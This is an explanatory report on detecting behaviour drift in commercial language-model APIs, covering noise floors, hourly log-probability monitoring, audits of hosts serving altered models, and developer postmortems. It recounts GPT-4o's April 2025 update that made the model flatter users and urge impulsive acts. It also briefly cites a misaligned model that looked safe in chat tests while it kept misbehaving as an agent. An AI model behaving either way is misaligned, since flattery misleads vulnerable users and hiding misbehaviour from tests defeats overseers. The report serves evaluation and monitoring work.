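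Paech had run the test in mid-August 2025, shortly after the launch of GPT-5, through the name `gpt-5-chat-latest`. Kirgis and colleagues repeated it through the same name in early October and compared results on the 14 opening messages the two runs shared. The model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August, and the ratio was roughly reversed in October. GPT-4o, tested through another alias on the same two occasions, scored about the same both times.

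GPT-4o's stability acts as a control. A change in the procedure between August and October, such as in the simulated user's behaviour, would probably have altered GPT-4o's scores too. The same dated snapshot of GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations, so a change in the grader can't explain the reversal.

The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. There were only 14 conversations per model, and the simulated user was told to follow the chatbot's lead. A slightly more cautious early reply could therefore make the remaining turns safer, so a modest change in the model could change the score a lot. The score also depends on the grader. Student assistants scored the October conversations by hand, and their totals favoured helpful behaviour by about 2.6 to 1, far less than a factor of ten. Nobody scored the August conversations by hand. The students' ratings of single behaviours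 agreed only moderately with each other (correlation 0.41).

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that behaviour can change dramatically even when the model, product, interface and version stay the same. The evidence shows only that the name and interface stayed the same. OpenAI's documentation described `gpt-5-chat-latest` as pointing to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using at the time, so a new snapshot in those two months would have been consistent with the documentation. AI companies had also said publicly that they were trying to reduce this kind of harmful behaviour, and it did decrease. Even so, anyone who measured it in August and quoted the figure in October would have been badly wrong, with no sign of the change in their own software.

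The same study also found that results from an API alias may not hold for the consumer product. In October the researchers repeated the conversations by hand on the ChatGPT website, pasting in each message. GPT-4o showed about 1.7 times as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. For GPT-5 the gap was much smaller, and in harmful behaviour it was within the margin of error. OpenAI had described both aliases as matching the models in ChatGPT. System prompts, safety filters or routing on the website may account for the difference, and comparing API results from two dates would not detect changes in any of them.

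### How much change appears when nothing has changed

The *noise floor* of a comparison is how much its results differ when the model has stayed the same. A difference between two dates is evidence that the model changed only if it exceeds the noise floor.

For one of their tasks, an opinion survey, Chen, Zaharia and Zou ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice to measure how much its answers varied without a version change. The two runs of the March version differed on 2.8% of the questions, and the two runs of the June version differed on 7.0%. Between the March and June versions, the answers differed on 27%.

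A little algebra shows how to use these three figures. For a given question, let $p_a$ be the probability that the March version gives answer $a$, and $q_a$ the probability for the June version. Two runs of the March version agree with probability $\sum_a p_a^2$, two runs of the June version with probability $\sum_a q_a^2$, and one run of each with probability $\sum_a p_a q_a$. Writing $D$ for the corresponding rates of disagreement,

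$$D_{\text{between}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_{\text{March}} + D_{\text{June}}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a (p_a - q_a)^2 .$$

The right-hand side is zero for any question on which the two versions have the same answer probabilities, however random their answers are. Averaged over the survey, the left-hand side is 27% minus 4.9%, or about 22%. Since the right-hand side can't exceed 1 for any question, the model's answer probabilities must have changed on at least 22% of the questions.

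The floor measured on one task can't be applied to another, because it depends on the temperature, the length of the answer and what counts as a difference. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times each and counted the distinct replies as a share of the runs. At a temperature of zero, the share was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. At 0.7, it was 0.99 for both, so almost every reply was worded differently.

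A share of 0.24 means that 30 runs produced about seven different texts. The chance that the next reply will differ also depends on how often each text appeared. If 24 of the replies were identical and six were one-off variants, any two runs would match 63% of the time. If the seven texts were equally common, two runs would match only about one time in seven. The experiment was also small, had a single author, and measured wording rather than outcomes. Judged by wording, a model at a temperature of 0.7 would appear to have changed completely between any two tests, even on the same afternoon.

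Asking a model the same questions repeatedly makes smaller changes in its performance detectable. *ChatLog* (2023) describes an early attempt to record ChatGPT's replies over time through the alias `gpt-3.5-turbo`. The researchers kept the default temperature of 1, which makes the replies quite random, and compensated by sending the same 1,000 questions three times a day. Chen, Zaharia and Zou report that most of the performance shifts in that project were below 5%, far smaller than those they found in their own work. Daily records also show when a change happened, and continuous monitoring adds statistical tests between the dates of full evaluations.

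### The smallest change a test can detect

Kaplan argues that researchers should state a drift test's precision before reporting its results. He built a set of questions about a model's tendencies, such as whether it would decline resources or access that its task doesn't require, and ran it twice on every configuration of Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On the questions about extra resources, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Of the 40 pairs of runs on these questions, two showed a statistically significant difference, which is the number expected from a test at the 5% level when nothing has changed.

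Kaplan used the spread to calculate the smallest change that his test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the usual 5% significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% chance of clearing it). This minimum ranged from about 3 to 11 points on the questions about extra resources, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering. It ranged from 11 to 23 points on a set of 35 harmful requests, so a model's compliance rate on those requests could have risen by 10 points without the test reliably detecting it.

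Most of the noise came from the models. The automatic grader contributed 2% to 16% of it, and it gave 98.5% of replies the same label when it scored them again. Adding questions would therefore reduce the noise more than improving the grader would, but the questions would need to be distinct. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question, and the models tended to succeed or fail on them together, which made the variance up to three times as large as it would have been for independent questions. An analyst who treated every paraphrase as separate evidence would report too small a margin of error and find drift that isn't there.

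Rare failures need very large tests. To distinguish a failure rate of $p_1$ from one of $p_2$ with the same 80% chance, a tester needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent replies on each date. Kaplan's example is a rise from 0.4% to 0.9%, which takes about 4,000. The shop would need about the same number to detect its provider's switch to a newer model, which raised the failure rate from 2.1% to 3.1%, and it tested only 1,000.

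The shop can do better by using the same 1,000 requests both times and comparing the results one by one. With $r$ and $s$ again standing for the shares that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right, the standard error of the change in the failure rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r+s-(r-s)^2}{n}} .$$

If the newer model fails on an extra 1% of requests and every other result stays the same, the standard error is 0.31 points, and the one-point rise in the failure rate is more than three standard errors. If chance also flips 1% of results in each direction, $r$ is 2% and $s$ is 1%. The rise is still one point, but the standard error increases to 0.55 points and the rise is no longer significant.

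Even identical weights may give slightly different scores on different machines. Kaplan saw differences of up to about 3 points between server instances running the same unmodified model, although these were barely distinguishable from noise. A customer testing a commercial model cannot control which machines run it.

### When a second test finds nothing

A comparison that finds no change can rule out only changes above a certain size, in the settings that the test used. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 answers to medical questions, three-quarters of them subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct answers. With reasoning switched on, the two differed by only 1.2 points on the questions about extra resources, with an upper limit of about 3 points. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave the safe answer 30 points less often. An operator who tested with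 reasoning on and later turned it off to save money would have had no warning of this change.

Kaplan altered these small models on purpose, so the experiment doesn't measure how often commercial updates have hidden effects. It shows that a finding of "no change" applies to the configuration tested. It also shows that a single overall score can miss changes. In a preliminary run with seven groups of questions, the overall score didn't move, although results on two of the groups had clearly shifted.

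A second test can also miss a change that was made and reversed between the two tests. Kirgis and colleagues recount that in April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, users complained that it had become absurdly flattering, and the company reversed the update after a week. Someone who tested the model at the start of April and again in May could have found the same failure rate twice and concluded that nothing had happened. Two tests also can't establish a rate of drift, because they don't show when a change happened. If a provider replaced a snapshot once during a three-month gap, the estimate was sound until that day and wrong from then on, and dividing the total change by three gives a monthly rate that doesn't match any of the three months.

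When the scores do differ, the comparison does not show which part of the system changed. The test questions may also become less useful once they are public, because a developer can train on similar material, and the score may then improve more than the model's behavior elsewhere. Kaplan cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which further safety training on chat-style prompts made a misaligned model look well behaved in chat tests, while it continued to misbehave on tasks where it acted as an agent. If the shop reuses its January questions, it should keep them private and add new ones each time.

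A tester can narrow down the cause by sending the questions to both the old snapshot and the new one on the second date. If the old snapshot's score has also moved, then the test procedure, the machines or something else around the model has changed. If only the new snapshot's score differs, the release is the likely cause. This test works only while the old snapshot is still available. Narayanan and Kapoor could check the prime-number result in 2023 by putting new questions to the March version of GPT-4, which OpenAI was still serving. Kirgis and colleagues used an alias that gave no way to return to the model of August 2025, so only its saved conversations are left to compare.

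## Continuous monitoring of live model services

Testing a model more often than every few months would show when a change happened and catch changes that the provider soon reversed, but benchmarks are too expensive to run every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes DailyBench, a project that ran a light version of a standard benchmark suite on five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

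At 25 cents per run, hourly runs would cost about $2,200 a year for each model. Chauvin and colleagues counted 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and monitoring all of them this way would cost about $1.8 million a year. Their own method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint.

### One character in, one token out

A reply normally contains only the sampled tokens, but some APIs also return the log probabilities of the five to 20 most likely candidates for each token. These are much more informative than the reply. Suppose an update lowers one token's probability from 60% to 59%, which moves its log probability from −0.511 to −0.528. To detect the change from replies alone, a tester would need about 38,000 replies from before the update and another 38,000 from after it. With log probabilities, ten readings before and ten after would be enough to put the change at nearly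 four standard errors, if individual readings have a standard deviation of about 0.01 (an invented figure).

Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token of output, and record the list of log probabilities. They repeat the request many times and average the values for each token. Sometimes a token drops off the returned list. In that case they fill in the lowest value on that list, since the missing one can't be higher. To compare an earlier window of readings with a later one, they calculate

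$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i-\bar b_i\right| ,$$

where $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are token $i$'s average log probabilities in the two windows and $n$ is the number of tokens that appear in either. For example, if three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in the earlier window and −0.52, −1.15 and −3.40 in the later one, the gaps are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.40, and $S$ is about 0.16.

A *permutation test* shows whether a gap of that size could be due to chance. The tester mixes the readings from both windows, splits them at random into two windows of the same size, and recalculates $S$, repeating this many times. If the service hasn't changed, it makes no difference which window a reading came from, so the real gap should be typical of the shuffled ones. If only three of 1,000 shuffles produce a gap of 0.16 or more, the p-value is 0.003 and the tester concludes that something changed.

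The test makes few assumptions about how the readings vary, but it does assume that readings from an unchanged service are interchangeable. If the readings depend on how busy the service is, readings from the same hour will be more alike than readings from different times of day, and the p-value may be too small.

### Why identical requests return different values

When Chauvin and colleagues sent the prompt "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks in August 2025, each token's log probability kept fluctuating around its average. Random sampling of tokens can't explain this variation, because the API reports the probabilities from before a token is sampled.

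The cause is that computers store these numbers to a limited precision and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 does the same. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that the order of additions can depend on the size of the *batch*, the group of requests that the server processes together. For small batches, the software may split a long sum between several cores of the GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time, but the result changed with batch size. Many people assume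 that the order varies because any core may finish first, but according to the paper, this is not what happens when a language model runs. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which a customer can neither see nor control.

Hardware and software also matter because different GPU models or library versions can round numbers differently, and a provider may send successive requests to different machines. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) raises the possibility that an attacker could work out a provider's hardware, batch size or load from this variation.

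These differences also affect test scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests of four small models on two and four GPUs. The standard deviation of their accuracy reached 1.6 percentage points on 500 maths problems and 8.4 points on a much smaller set of competition problems. *LLM-42* (2026) explains how tiny rounding differences can cause this variation by passing from layer to layer and token to token until the model picks a different token, and the rest of the answer builds on that token.

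Engineers can make the software add numbers in the same order at any batch size, but this slows the service. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a case in which a popular serving package processed up to 52% less text per second in its deterministic mode. Commercial hosts have little reason to accept such a slowdown, so a monitor has to account for the noise.

### The controlled test

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark, TinyChange, to produce models with known changes. It makes 58 variants of a model by training it for 1 to 512 more steps, removing a fraction of its weights, or adding random noise to every weight. They applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 variants, and compared three ways of telling a variant from its original.

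| Method | Each reading | Detection score | Cost of hourly readings for a year | Smallest share of weights removed that it detected well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | One prompt, one token | 0.915 | $0.14 | 1/1,024 |
| Small benchmark | 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 | 1/16 |
| Output comparison | 25 prompts, 50 tokens each | 0.670 | $146 | 1/2 |

The detection score is the AUROC, which here is the chance that a variant produces a larger gap than an unchanged copy does. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one answer to each prompt every hour. Each comparison used ten readings per side, so an hourly monitor would need about ten hours after a change to collect enough readings.

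The scores of log-probability tracking and the small benchmark are too close to rank with confidence, with 95% intervals of 0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944, respectively. Log-probability tracking is clearly cheaper, at about 1/2,400 of the benchmark's price, and more sensitive to the smallest changes, in several cases detecting a single step of training.

All three methods performed poorly on variants made with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

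The test was also easier than real monitoring because it ran on only one type of GPU. The researchers mixed their prompts with random requests to imitate a busy service, but a commercial endpoint may also spread requests across several kinds of machine, which would probably make its readings noisier.

### Four months of hourly readings

The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. Monitoring of some endpoints started late or ended early, so the observation time across all endpoints totals 42.8 years.

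With hourly checks, a test at the usual 5% level would give about 440 false alarms per endpoint per year. Even a level of one in 10,000 would give nearly one a year, about as often as the study found changes. Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a much stricter rule. Every hour they compared the latest 24 readings with the previous 24, and they reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

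An $S$ of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the listed tokens changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the rule would miss many of the subtle changes that the method caught in the controlled test. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses *e-values*, which are numbers that average at most 1 as long as nothing has changed. A monitor can multiply the e-values from successive checks. If nothing has changed, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

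Under their strict rule, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Years of observation | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
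| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Total | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

If OpenAI's endpoints had changed at the overall rate, they would have been expected to change about six times, and the chance of seeing no changes would have been about 0.3%. OpenAI's models therefore seem to have been steadier than average, at least when measured by large changes in the first token. At least one of the endpoints was a dated snapshot, which should be steady. During the same period, the researchers detected a change in OpenAI's GPT-4o on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, although the two companies may not have been serving the same snapshot.

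Most individual providers have too little data to be ranked. Crusoe's rate comes from a single event, and DeepSeek's rate of zero comes from about five weeks of readings.

Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, but they also made up most of the sample. Assuming that only OpenAI, xAI and Azure served closed models, open-weight endpoints changed about 1.1 times a year and closed ones about 0.3 times. The published weights of an open model don't change, but a host can still change the precision, the serving software or the model itself, so these endpoints may be less stable than customers expect.

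Turning such rates into an expected lifetime for an estimate takes more assumptions, partly because the changes were unevenly spread. The study found no changes on 160 endpoints but three on a single DeepSeek model at Fireworks. Two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and the paid version of an endpoint, so there were slightly fewer than 37 separate events.

### What an alarm means

Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about the changes they had detected by then. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Hosts differ in how much they disclose, and Abraham and Bucknall scored seven of them on disclosure. Without confirmation from providers, the researchers can't calculate how often their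 rule raises a false alarm or misses a real change on live services.

An alarm may also come from a harmless change. In one case at Chutes, the tokens in the list changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. The statistic can also exaggerate a change, because it gives every listed token the same weight. A token that falls from 0.3% to 0.1% moves $S$ as much as one that falls from 60% to 20%, although users will almost never see the rare token.

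An alarm also does not identify the cause. A new model, lower precision, a different system prompt or a software upgrade could each produce the same jump in $S$. Chauvin and colleagues consider this acceptable because any systematic change in output can affect users, and they suggest using the method to decide when to run a fuller test. The limit on drift depends on $V$, the share of requests on which two versions give different outcomes. $S$ does not estimate $V$, so a customer who gets an alarm still has to rerun the original test to estimate it.

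The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm, because a provider could change only what comes after the first token. For example, it might shorten answers at busy times by raising the probability of the token that ends a reply. The shop's assistant also has a system prompt, retrieved documents and a return policy, and sending the provider a bare "x" tests none of them.

A dishonest provider could recognise a request that consists only of "x" and always answer it with the original model. It could also refuse very short requests. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, which makes each reading more expensive. OpenAI didn't set this minimum on its own API, so the change may have had nothing to do with monitoring.

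The biggest obstacle is that most endpoints don't return log probabilities. Of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that answered Chauvin and colleagues' test request, 164 (23%) returned them.

### Monitoring from the tokens alone

A method that needs only the model's reply would work on many more endpoints. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts called *border inputs*, for which two or more tokens are almost tied for the highest score. At a very low temperature, a tiny change in the scores is enough to make one of these tokens much more likely than the others.

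Suppose the top two tokens have scores 0.01 apart and an update widens the gap to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the leading token's share of the two rises from 50.2% to 51.2%, which would take thousands of replies to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises from 73% to more than 99%. The researchers prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, small changes to the weights become impossible to detect if one token is clearly ahead, and ever easier to detect if the top tokens are tied.

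Finding border inputs takes no inside knowledge. The researchers send random one-token prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keep those whose answers differ. They found at least one border input on 73% of 131 endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts, and on 78% after trying more and allowing some models to spend extra tokens on reasoning.

For each endpoint, they then collect 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a reference, and later send each input three more times. They measure the change with the total variation distance between the old and new replies. If a tie is even and the model is unchanged, the three new replies will be identical one time in four, which gives a distance of 0.5, the same as when the tie has broken for good. All five inputs would give this result by chance only about once in 1,000 checks.

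On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, this method reached a detection score of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The closest competing method that also used only output tokens reached 0.88 for $67. This method did almost as well as log-probability tracking.

The researchers checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days. At that scale, one or two chance alarms on individual days would be normal, so they counted a change only when the average distance had stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then stayed above it for at least four more. They found eight changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. This is nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, but the two studies used different endpoints and detection rules, and eight is a small number of events.

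One of the eight changes is confirmed. Together AI's public changelog records that on 29 January the company redirected the name of a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter one. Together AI announced the switch, so it wasn't a silent update. Two more of the changes affected the same DeepSeek model at two other hosts, around the time Together AI redirected that model too.

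The method oddly depends on noise. Exact ties between scores should almost never happen, and the researchers attribute the ones they found to rounding and to the varying batches described above. If they are right, switching to deterministic serving would remove many of the ties and set off the alarm even if the weights had not changed.

### Comparing an endpoint with the genuine model

A monitor that compares an endpoint with its own past can't detect that the host was serving the wrong model from the first day. For that, a tester needs a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect about ten replies to each of 25 prompts from the endpoint and the same number from a trusted copy of the model. They then estimate a distance between the two:

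$$D^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(z,z')+\mathbb{E}\,k(w,w')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z,w) .$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are two replies from the trusted copy, $w$ and $w'$ are two from the endpoint, and $k$ counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. If both sources serve the same model, replies from different sources match as often as replies from the same source, so the distance is zero. This is the same noise-floor calculation used for GPT-3.5's survey answers, except that it counts partial matches between long replies instead of exact matches between short ones.

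In simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a quantized or watermarked model (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written). It was much less likely to detect a change when the host only halved the numerical precision. Its poor score on TinyChange is consistent with this, since many of TinyChange's alterations are far smaller.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. Perplexity failed on all four models, Amazon Bedrock on three and Groq on two. Some deviations were large, with Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than $1. The researchers disclose that one of them, Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and say they shared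 nothing with any of the providers before publication.

A customer can't tell from a failed audit how much worse the endpoint is. On a coding task, the distance between providers' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy differences. Two endpoints can both get nearly everything wrong in different ways, which produces a large distance but almost no difference in accuracy.

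In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested such audits against a provider who is trying to cheat. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style were only about 50% accurate at telling quantized models from the originals. Asking the model what it was didn't help, since most models can give their family name but not their size or precision. Model Equality Testing did no better than chance when a provider sent only a fifth of requests to the quantized model. Exact comparison can wrongly flag honest providers. At a temperature of zero, none of 100 replies from commercial hosts exactly matched those from the researchers' own copy, a mismatch that can occur without cheating.

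Benchmark scores usually didn't reveal quantization either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% when quantized. A swap that hardly changes a benchmark score probably has little effect on the failure rate for similar requests. But quantization sometimes has a larger effect. It lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's score on a set of maths problems from 20.4% to 15.2%.

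Cai and colleagues consider log probabilities the strongest evidence available from software, but their method compares them with those of a reference copy of the model, so it does not work when the weights are secret. Log-probability tracking avoids this problem by comparing an endpoint's log probabilities with its own earlier ones. Cai and colleagues also tested a hardware solution, a *trusted execution environment*, in which the chip certifies which code and weights are running. It reduced the amount of text served by less than 3% when 64 requests ran at once, but the provider has to install it and customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

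Later work has examined resellers that offer access to other companies' models through a single API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports an audit of three of them using Model Equality Testing. One reseller's replies under the names GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 differed from the official models' replies on both a maths and a science test. The paper cautions that passing would not prove that a reseller serves the official model, because the test covers only the questions the auditors asked.

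Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, made such audits much cheaper. They ask a model to pick an item from a short list, such as a number or a colour, because models choose some items more often than others and these preferences differ between models. 250 requests spread over five such questions cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and were usually enough to tell 16 models apart, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The test needs only the replies and a trusted source to compare them with, not log probabilities. But for some models, a minor configuration change made the same model fail the test, so a customer whose reseller fails can't tell whether the reseller substituted the model or added a hidden system prompt.

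## Developers' own reports of updates that went wrong

Outside monitoring can show that an endpoint has changed, but not why. The developer knows what it changed, when, and after which tests, and occasionally publishes an account. OpenAI published one in May 2025, and Anthropic published others in September 2025 and April 2026, each time after many users had complained. These accounts cover seven changes, only one of which involved new model weights.

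### An update that users preferred

In April 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and its default model was GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. For each update, engineers test many small changes to the training recipe separately, then combine them in one newly fine-tuned model. During reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model writes answers, several *reward signals* score them, and the model learns to give more answers like the high-scoring ones.

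A simple way to combine such signals is a weighted sum,

$$R=\sum_k w_k r_k ,$$

where $r_k$ is the score from signal $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. OpenAI has not published its formula, but invented numbers show how a small adjustment can tip the balance. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and a signal based on users' approval scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the frank answer wins by 0.05. If the second weight rises to 0.7, the flattering answer wins by 0.05, and training now pushes the model towards flattery.

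The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had held flattery in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published a few days earlier, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The updated model showed what is technically called *sycophancy*. It praised users extravagantly, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

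The update generally did well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert staff who tried the model by hand said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reaction.

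Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a slightly different account of those doubts. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened an internal chat channel to discuss it. They also report that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back to the new version daily.

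The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, and OpenAI had used the same kind of click to train the update, so a model that had become sycophantic would be expected to score well. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022. Repeating all its tests on the old and new versions would have given OpenAI little reason to doubt the old results, because the tests did not measure the behaviour that changed.

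OpenAI also writes that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Flattery matters more when a user is deciding whether to stop taking a medicine than when they are formatting a spreadsheet. Tests chosen for the earlier mix of requests would have given too little weight to personal advice even if the model had stayed the same.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode therefore lasted about five days, slightly less than the week Kirgis and colleagues give.

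Returning to the old version did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI said the restored model behaved in a more balanced way, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it dated from late March and that chief executive Sam Altman had included it among the updates he called too sycophantic. A test result for the March version became valid again at the end of April, but it still did not measure flattery. OpenAI has not published a measured rate of sycophantic answers for either version, so the size of the change is unknown.

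OpenAI gave customers little warning. It expected the update to be subtle, did not announce it proactively, and admits that its release notes contained too little information. On the day the rollout finished, Altman did post that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Someone with an older reliability estimate could have learned from this post that the model had changed, but not which behaviours to retest.

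### Faulty servers behind unchanged models

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the software and servers that run the models, rather than to changes in the models. Anthropic offers Claude through its own API and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, on three families of chip, and aims for equal quality on all of them.

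The first fault began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature, the ability to handle up to a million tokens of text at once. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load between servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

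A fault of this size is hard to find by testing. Anthropic does not say how much worse the misrouted answers were, so suppose the shop's assistant ran on Sonnet 4 and failed 25 percentage points more often on misrouted requests. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, its overall failure rate would rise from 2.1% to 2.3%. Detecting that rise would take about 84,000 replies on each date, by the earlier sample-size formula. In the worst hour the rate would reach 6.1%, and fewer than 400 replies would be enough, but only if the shop tested in that hour.

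The fault affected a much larger share of users than the 0.8% suggests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during the fault had at least one message misrouted. Even if every message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of being affected at least once. The routing was also "sticky", so once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages were likely to go there too. A test of single, unrelated requests would average over good and bad servers, while some customers would have long conversations that went wrong throughout.

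The second fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic deployed on 25 August. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a Thai word might appear in an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in a program. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes an early notice in which Anthropic said the problem with Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours, on dates that match this fault. He found the case notable because complaints about declining models often prove unfounded.

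An earlier workaround had hidden the third fault for months. To pick a token, the software finds the most probable candidates and draws one at random. Anthropic's software calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. Different parts of the software could then rank different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out of the candidates. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 for requests at a temperature of zero and added the workaround.

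In late August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround. This exposed a second bug, in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Suppose a customer asks how many days they have to return a purchase, and the shop's assistant gives the token "14" a 90% probability. If the bug drops "14" from the list of candidates, the assistant has to choose among answers it rated much less likely, even though its weights encode the right one.

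The effect depended on the batch size and on unrelated details, such as which operations had just run and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Customers therefore could not have reproduced the conditions of an earlier test, even with identical prompts and settings.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and an initial release to a small group. It says these evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It had also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these reports from the usual complaints, and it opened an investigation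 in late August. When complaints jumped on 29 August, it did not immediately connect them to that day's change in load balancing.

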